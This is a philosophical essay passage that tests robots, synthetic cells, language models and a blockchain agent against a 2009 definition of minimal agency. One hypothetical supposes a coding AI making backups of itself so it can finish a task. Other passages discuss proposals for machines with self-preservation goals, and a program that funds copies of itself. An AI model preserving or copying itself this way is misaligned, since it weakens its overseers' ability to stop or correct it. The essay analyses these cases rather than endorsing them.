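The psychologist James Taylor reported an experiment in 1962 in which a person wore glasses that swapped left and right, and gradually learned to act normally again. In 2000, Di Paolo built a simulated robot that did something similar. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) describes his model as a minimal replication of Taylor's experiment.

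The robot had two wheels and two light sensors, one on each side. A small artificial neural network turned the sensor readings into movement. The connections leading to a neuron did not change as long as its activity stayed within a certain range. If the neuron became too active or too inactive, those connections changed until its activity returned to the range. Ashby had proposed the same principle for the brain.

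Di Paolo used simulated evolution to find networks that took the robot to a series of lights and kept its neurons within their range. He then swapped the two sensors, so a light on the left registered on the right and the robot turned away from it. This also drove neurons out of their range, so their connections began to change, and after a long time some robots approached lights again. The swap had never occurred during their evolution, so no rule for dealing with it could have evolved.

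Di Paolo chose the range for the robot's neurons, and a neuron outside it was no closer to ceasing to exist. Of the 2009 conditions, the robot comes closest to meeting asymmetry, because the state of its network changes how light affects its movement. It does not meet the individuality condition, because the computer keeps every neuron running whatever the robot does.

The range also has nothing to do with lights, so a robot whose neurons settled while it circled in the dark would be just as stable. The robots recovered because evolution had linked stability with approaching lights, much as natural selection linked *E. coli*'s attraction to certain chemicals with feeding. The 2010 model was used to explore whether instability could also help an already adapted animal switch between patterns of behaviour.

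### Soft robots that could come to harm

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observe that researchers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose that an intelligent machine should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation. They suggest building it from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that it could register damage to its body. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think a robot able to sense threats to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide it. The 2009 definition does not require feelings, so the robot could be an agent even if they are wrong about this.

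In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) develops the proposal with the example of a robot that correctly identifies threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. The robot does well by its designer's standard while letting itself be destroyed. Sims wants machines to have self-concern, a tendency to return to states compatible with their continued self-maintenance. On his account, a system does this by measuring its own condition and comparing it with optimal states encoded in it.

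A soft robot could have two limits, one in its program and one in its material. If its rubber skin tears when stretched by more than 30 per cent, but an engineer has mistakenly programmed it to allow 40 per cent, the skin would tear when the robot followed its program. The engineer chose the 40 per cent limit, but the 30 per cent limit depends on the rubber, so the engineer can be wrong about it.

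That is an advance on Di Paolo's robot, but a breaking point alone does not give a system its own norm, since a rubber band has one too. The limit would become the robot's own norm only if the robot's activity maintained the parts that make that activity possible. For example, its skin might hold in the fluid that moves its limbs, and it might use those limbs to collect material for repairing the skin. Sims similarly requires a self-concerned system to take in energy and use it to defend its boundary and keep producing itself. He also points out that simulated evolution still depends on designers, because people choose the conditions of the simulation and how to score success.

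### Droplets and synthetic cells

Chemists can make objects that move by themselves without any program. In 2007 Martin Hanczyc and colleagues described oil droplets containing a fuel that reacts with alkaline water to form a soap-like substance. When more of this substance collects on one side of a droplet, the surface tension becomes uneven, which makes the oil inside circulate and moves the droplet. The movement carries the droplet away from its waste and into fresh alkaline water, where the reaction can continue.

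Chemistry determines the conditions under which the droplet keeps moving, and the droplet's movement helps maintain those conditions. But the droplet cannot make more fuel or respond to a shortage, so it stops when the fuel runs out. It is therefore much like a candle flame, though it has a clearer boundary and can travel.

In 2004, Vincent Noireaux and Albert Libchaber made something closer to a cell by enclosing the protein-making machinery of *E. coli* in tiny sacs of fatty molecules, together with DNA coding for proteins. The sacs stopped making protein after a few hours. When the researchers added a gene for a protein that forms pores in the membrane, nutrients could enter from outside, and production continued for up to four days.

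The sac thus made a part that changed its exchange with its surroundings and prolonged its activity. This resembles the adaptive modulation that the 2009 definition requires, but the pores did not open or close according to the sac's needs. The sac also did not make its own membrane or replace the machinery that made the proteins, so it could only delay the point at which it stopped working.

In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium with only 473 genes. They had designed the genome, made it chemically and transplanted it into a bacterium of a related species. The resulting cells grew and divided in a rich broth. The researchers decided which genes to include, but the cell's metabolism determines what the cell needs.

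This cell meets the individuality condition and has norms of its own. It is less clear how much the cell does, because it cannot swim and the broth supplies most of what it needs. It therefore has few occasions to regulate its interaction with its surroundings, so a synthetic cell can be fully alive while only barely being an agent.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue that only cells can show minimal agency and that a machine's apparent agency belongs to its makers. One of their reasons is that organisms come from earlier organisms, whereas flames form spontaneously. The 2016 bacterium meets this condition because its genome started working inside a living cell. But the first organisms on Earth cannot have come from earlier organisms, so such descent cannot be a requirement for agency in general.

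Soto and Sonnenschein also argue that an organism's functions depend on the particular molecules it consists of, whereas a hammer can be made of many materials and a program can run on different computers. This is true of existing organisms, but it does not show that no other materials would work. Their argument that an artificial agent would be unable to maintain itself or make its own hardware is more convincing. It is a good reason to doubt that present machines are agents, and they conclude only that machines are unlikely to become agents.

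### Language models, condition by condition

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. During training, it predicts how existing text continues, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers in the model to make the correct continuation more likely. People or other programs then rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they rated highly more likely. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the 2009 conditions to these models as they were up to mid-2025.

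They accept that language models would count as agents on some other views of the mind. On one such view, thinking consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, as a person does who reads that it will rain and decides to take an umbrella. If that is right, a model that draws the same inference thinks too. They base their own verdict on how the models exist and what sustains them.

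**Individuality.** A language model is not the product of its own activity, because people make and maintain it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the model, the fixed series of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware. The hardware works in the same way whatever it is processing, and remains intact when it is processing nothing. Using a trained model also leaves no trace in it. They compare the model with the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. Unlike the model, he has a body to keep alive.

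**Normativity.** A language model is in no danger of running down if it answers badly. People chose the measure of error used in training, and that measure has nothing to do with what keeps the model in existence. This lack of anything at stake is a better argument than the other evidence Barandiaran and Almendros give, which is that models do not notice their mistakes unless prompted, although they can often find a mistake when asked. That evidence was already weak in 2025 because, as they themselves report, some models had been trained to review their own reasoning. A program can also correct a sum without having anything to lose by getting it wrong.

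Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models have purposes, but call them "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bounded". Models learn from texts that people wrote for particular purposes, so their output often has a purposeful structure. For example, a model writing a recipe will put the steps in an order that leads to a meal. Further training keeps the output within bounds that people find acceptable.

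**Interactional asymmetry.** Language models only partly fail this condition. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare its response to something rolling downhill along a path set by the prompt. But each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it can alter the path as it goes, especially if it has been set up to write plans and use tools.

Barandiaran and Almendros call language models interlocutor automata rather than agents. An automaton can carry out a complicated series of operations without human help, but it does not set its own norms. They also describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", because it lets people converse with a vast body of human writing. The person supplies part of the conversation, much as someone can imagine an absent friend's replies, but ChatGPT's replies come from outside the person's mind.

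### Longer work and self-set norms

Barandiaran and Almendros describe five ways in which engineers were turning language models into what the industry calls agents: giving them a stored memory, having them write plans, having them evaluate their own output, connecting them to tools, and letting several work together. They thought it was too early to say how well such systems would perform, because mistakes could build up with nobody there to correct them. A cook who gets 98 per cent of a recipe right might still ruin the cake by putting it in the fridge instead of the oven. If a task has fifty steps, each with a 98 per cent chance of success, and any mistake ruins the result, it will succeed only about 36 per cent of the time.

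That doubt was about performance and is now out of date. Systems based on language models now work on some programming tasks for hours. A system repairing a piece of software, for example, might change the code, run a test, read the error message and try something else, keeping notes on what has failed. The notes and the changed code determine much of what it reads next, so it does far more than respond passively to its first prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that models have no internal state also matters less once the notes count as part of the system.

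However, working longer does not give the system norms of its own. If the tests never pass, it can still run as well as it would after a success. Someone could stop it midway, store its notes for a month and restart it with nothing lost. It might learn to make backups of itself so that it could finish the repair, but it would then be preserving itself for the sake of the task, whereas a bacterium looks for food to keep itself going.

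How long a system runs can also have little to do with how capable it is. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) reports a program that ran for 2.36 days with a neural network of only 416 connections, all of fixed strength. The run needed two restarts, but otherwise continued because a computer kept submitting the program's next step. Its length does not show that the network had acquired goals of its own.

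### An agent that pays to continue

Suzuki built this program to investigate whether software could be an individual under the 2009 definition. It runs partly on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together so that none can alter it alone. A fixed formula derives the strengths of the connections in the program's network from a secret key. At every step, the blockchain checks a proof that the network is still the one that belongs to the key, and it rejects the step if someone has substituted another network.

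In an extension of the design, the program also takes 10,000 units of currency from the agent's account for each step, and rejects the step if the balance is not above 10 million. In one run, the balance fell from 12 million to 10.32 million after 168 steps, 32 steps short of the limit. Suzuki tested the limit by draining another agent's account, and the blockchain rejected that agent's next step.

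The agent has to pay its costs but cannot earn anything. The operator funded its account with test-network currency, which is free and worthless. Nothing the network does can affect how long the money lasts, and someone else could always add more.

Suzuki concedes that a rule that halts the agent from outside does not give it a norm of its own. To have one, the agent would have to produce the organisation whose survival sets the norm. Suzuki therefore calls the result an "identity-bound state machine" and claims individuality only in the limited sense that the agent remains identifiable by its key.

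Even that claim is weaker than the individuality condition. The same key could start another agent elsewhere with a separate history, and anyone who copied the key could take over the original agent. Like an unusually secure name, the key lets other people recognise the agent, but it does not hold the agent together the way a membrane and metabolism hold a cell together.

An agent that earned the money to keep itself running would be a harder case. Suzuki describes a program by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami that sells digital works to pay for copies of itself, so buyers' choices determine which copies spread. Its dependence on buyers' tastes is not a decisive objection, since many flowers depend on what attracts bees. But the money only pays for other people's computers to go on running the program. If the program earned nothing, it would stop spreading, though its code would remain on the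 blockchain, as a machine remains when someone switches it off. Its income would be closer to food if the program had to use it to rebuild parts that were constantly breaking down.

### People and machines together

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) argues that a person and a device can together form an agent that meets all three conditions. She builds on the idea of the extended mind, proposed by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers in 1998, that a person and a device may form a single thinking system if they continuously affect each other while solving a problem. One of her examples is a person using a sensory substitution device, which might turn camera images into touch for someone who cannot see.

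Tomczyk accepts that the person alone supplies the intention and gives the activity its value, but she thinks the whole system is the agent, because the processes that carry out the activity are spread across the person and the device. This is plausible when each part helps to maintain the other. A blind person who relies on the device every day keeps it charged and repaired, and may develop habits that would disappear without it. It is less plausible for someone who uses a calculator once, because the two may affect each other closely for a minute, but neither depends on the other to continue.

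Tomczyk also lets the observer decide more than Barandiaran and colleagues wanted. The cognitive scientist Fred Cummins argued that if one treats a mother cat and her kitten as a single system, the warming comes from inside it and meets all three conditions. Tomczyk accepts this and concludes that researchers can draw the boundary according to their interests. But under the definition, the boundary was supposed to follow from how processes depend on one another. The cat and kitten may still qualify as one system on that basis, because the kitten depends on the mother, although the mother can live without the kitten.

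Tomczyk similarly concludes that a group can be an agent without being alive. The management scholar John Mingers objects that a group does not produce its members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had avoided this problem by treating acts of communication, instead of people, as the parts of a social system. Each communication leads to others, so the system produces its own parts. Mingers replies that this leaves out how people produce communications. Tomczyk grants that living members make a group's agency possible.

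Her argument bears on language models because people often write with them, though she leaves aside whether a machine could be an agent without a person. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a writer whose program suggests the rest of a sentence as she types, and who accepts the words as her own. They call this "midtended" agency, since the intention seems to form partly between the writer and the program. The program's suggestions may change what the writer wants to say, but she can still reject a sentence because it is not what she meant, and a bad sentence frustrates her purposes rather than the program's.

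### When anyone may set the goals

Some AI researchers cite the 2009 definition but reach the opposite conclusion about language models. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) wrote *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* to help organisations compare AI systems by how much agency they have. They summarise the normativity condition as requiring that an agent's behaviour be "guided by specific goals or objectives", which leaves out the requirement that the norms be the agent's own.

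Wissuchek and Zschech then combine the 2009 definition with an account by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders to get four conditions, which don't include individuality: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. They find that, by these conditions, large models show the most agency of any AI so far. A model can divide a goal such as managing a meeting into inviting people, writing an agenda and summarising the discussion. They acknowledge that users define the initial goals and that the functions of AI systems are still mostly imposed from outside.

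That concession would decide the question under the original condition but makes no difference under the weakened one. Di Paolo's robot would also satisfy the weakened condition, because the goal of approaching lights guided its behaviour, and so would the 1943 torpedo. The two verdicts on language models therefore do not conflict over any fact about the models. Wissuchek and Zschech say they are judging what systems do, not whether the systems have intentions of their own. Their result does not show that language models meet the 2009 conditions, though readers could easily think it does.

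A broader definition of agency is useful for some purposes. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe seven capacities that come in degrees, rather than drawing a single line between agents and everything else: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback, and doing these things without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle ranks low on this scale, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts when it detects dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents of a limited kind, since both differ from a grain of sand that a current happens to carry along the same path as the larva.

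| | 2009 definition | Wissuchek and Zschech | Chai and Railton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the system maintain itself as an individual? | Yes | No | No |
| Must it learn? | No | Yes | Learning is one of seven capacities |
| Can it be an agent if people set all its goals? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does agency come in degrees? | Not in the definition itself | Yes | Yes, along several dimensions |
| Is a language model that plans and uses tools an agent? | No | Yes | Yes, to some degree |

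The broader approach captures differences that the 2009 definition leaves out. By that definition, a bacterium in a sugar gradient is an agent, but a stone and a system that can plan and carry out a week's programming are not. Anyone who has to predict what the programming system will do, or limit the harm it might cause, needs to know about its planning and learning. In Chai and Railton's example of a driverless taxi, the passenger chooses the destination, but the car must decide how to avoid an accident without time to consult anyone. It can make a dangerous decision even if all its goals come from people.

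But the seven capacities do not show whether anything is good or bad for the system. If the vacuum cleaner fails to find dust, the floor stays dirty, but if the sponge larva fails to find a place to settle, it dies. Chai and Railton's profiles could be the same in both cases, because they describe how a system pursues a goal and not whether failure harms it. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, whereas agents in nature also form and change their ultimate goals. A machine that did this would score higher on their scale. Under the 2009 definition, it would also matter whether the machine had to meet any of its new goals to keep itself going.
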